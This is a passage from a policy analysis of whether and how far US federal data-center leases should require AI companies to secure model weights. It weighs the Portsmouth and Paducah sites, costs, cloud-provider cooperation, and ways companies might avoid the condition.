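| The same, with Portsmouth and 1 GW at each of the nine Army bases | 22 GW | 65 GW | 34% |

The 35 GW figure rests on two assumptions. The first is that the sites Epoch AI tracks have a little under half of the world's AI capacity, since its list leaves out many smaller data centers. The second is that almost three-quarters of that capacity is in the United States, the share that the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports for advanced AI clusters in May 2025.

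Most of the federal total depends on one project, at Portsmouth. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, plans a data center there along with 9.2 GW of gas generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). A security condition at Portsmouth would matter more than conditions at all the other announced sites combined, but the leaseholder, as at Savannah River, isn't an AI company.

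Opposition may keep some of the capacity from opening. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* reports that environmental groups and residents are fighting a data center on public land in Nevada, and that Representative Rashida Tlaib has introduced a bill to ban AI data centers on all federal land.

Federal sites will also come too late for the next few generations of models. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list of planned data centers should together have about 9.1 GW of computing power by 2028, and none belongs to the federal land programs. The smallest of the five, Colossus 2, would have about 1.5 GW. The federal site at Paducah would have just over 1.2 GW when construction finishes in 2032, according to NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026).

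A condition that applies to a small share of capacity could still cover an important model, because a company might train its best model at a single federal site, though the company would choose the site.

### How far should the condition reach?

The narrowest condition would apply only to sites that train the newest models. It would protect those models before release, along with their checkpoints and some of the research behind them. Only a few buildings would need the strictest measures, such as shielded rooms, and the host agency would inspect only property it already owns.

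Such a condition is also easy to avoid. A company could train at a private site and use the federal one to serve customers, so it would get the land and power without triggering the strict rules. The government could require the tenant to train its newest models at the federal site, but that would be a much bigger demand than requiring better security. It could also apply a moderate standard to any frontier weights on the site, so the company would gain less by moving its training elsewhere.

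Alternatively, the condition could require the company to protect a model trained at the federal site wherever it sent a copy, including compressed or lightly modified versions. This would cover copies held by cloud providers, where most end up. Confidential computing could help, because the company could send the weights encrypted and release the key only to machines verified to be running approved software. It wouldn't fully protect against someone who could physically tamper with the chips.

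Protecting every site that runs the model could easily cost more than the government's help is worth. In the earlier example, five years of security at a 1 GW site cost about $9 billion, with $3.65 billion for construction and operations and the rest in revenue lost to slower work. Suppose the company also serves the model from 4 GW of other sites, where protection costs another $3.65 billion per gigawatt but doesn't slow work. The total would be nearly $24 billion, slightly more than a two-year head start is worth in the middle case. If the other sites used lighter protection at a quarter of the price, the total would be about $13 billion, which a 13-month head start would cover.

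The cloud providers would have to agree too, although they get nothing from the federal lease. Amazon or Microsoft might accept an independent audit but refuse to let an Army inspector into a private data center. The obligation should also end at some point, because strict protection does little good once another company has published the weights of an equally capable model.

The broadest condition would make help depend on the company's entire security program. An auditor would examine every data center, office and laptop, and the way the company vets its staff. The audit would cover the risk that a stolen password lets a hacker into several sites, and it could help protect research ideas that never pass through the federal site. Nobody would need to argue about where a model had been trained.

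It would also require a company to change all its operations in return for help with one site. A company that gets a tenth of its computing from a federal data center would probably refuse, unless it already met most of the standard. The program might then mostly attract companies with good security and leave the worst-protected models no safer. A condition this broad would also increase the risk of an agency using a lease to punish a company in an unrelated dispute. And Amentum couldn't agree to the condition on a future tenant's behalf, so the AI company would have to sign before moving in.

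| Reach of the condition | Main gain | Main cost | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that train the newest models | Strong protection before release, at few sites | Little protection afterward | Train elsewhere and only serve customers from the federal site |
| Every place those weights go | Protection continues at cloud providers | Many more sites to secure and inspect | Train the best models elsewhere |
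| The whole company | Covers offices, staff and research ideas | A large burden in return for help with one site | Decline the site altogether |

Any of these conditions could push training to a less secure site. The software that lets Anthropic shift work among suppliers also makes it less dependent on any one landlord, including the government. Training is harder to move than customer requests, but a company can plan the move years ahead. If a strict condition sent a training run from a federal site with good basic protection to a private site with weaker protection, the weights would be easier to steal than if the government had set a somewhat looser condition.
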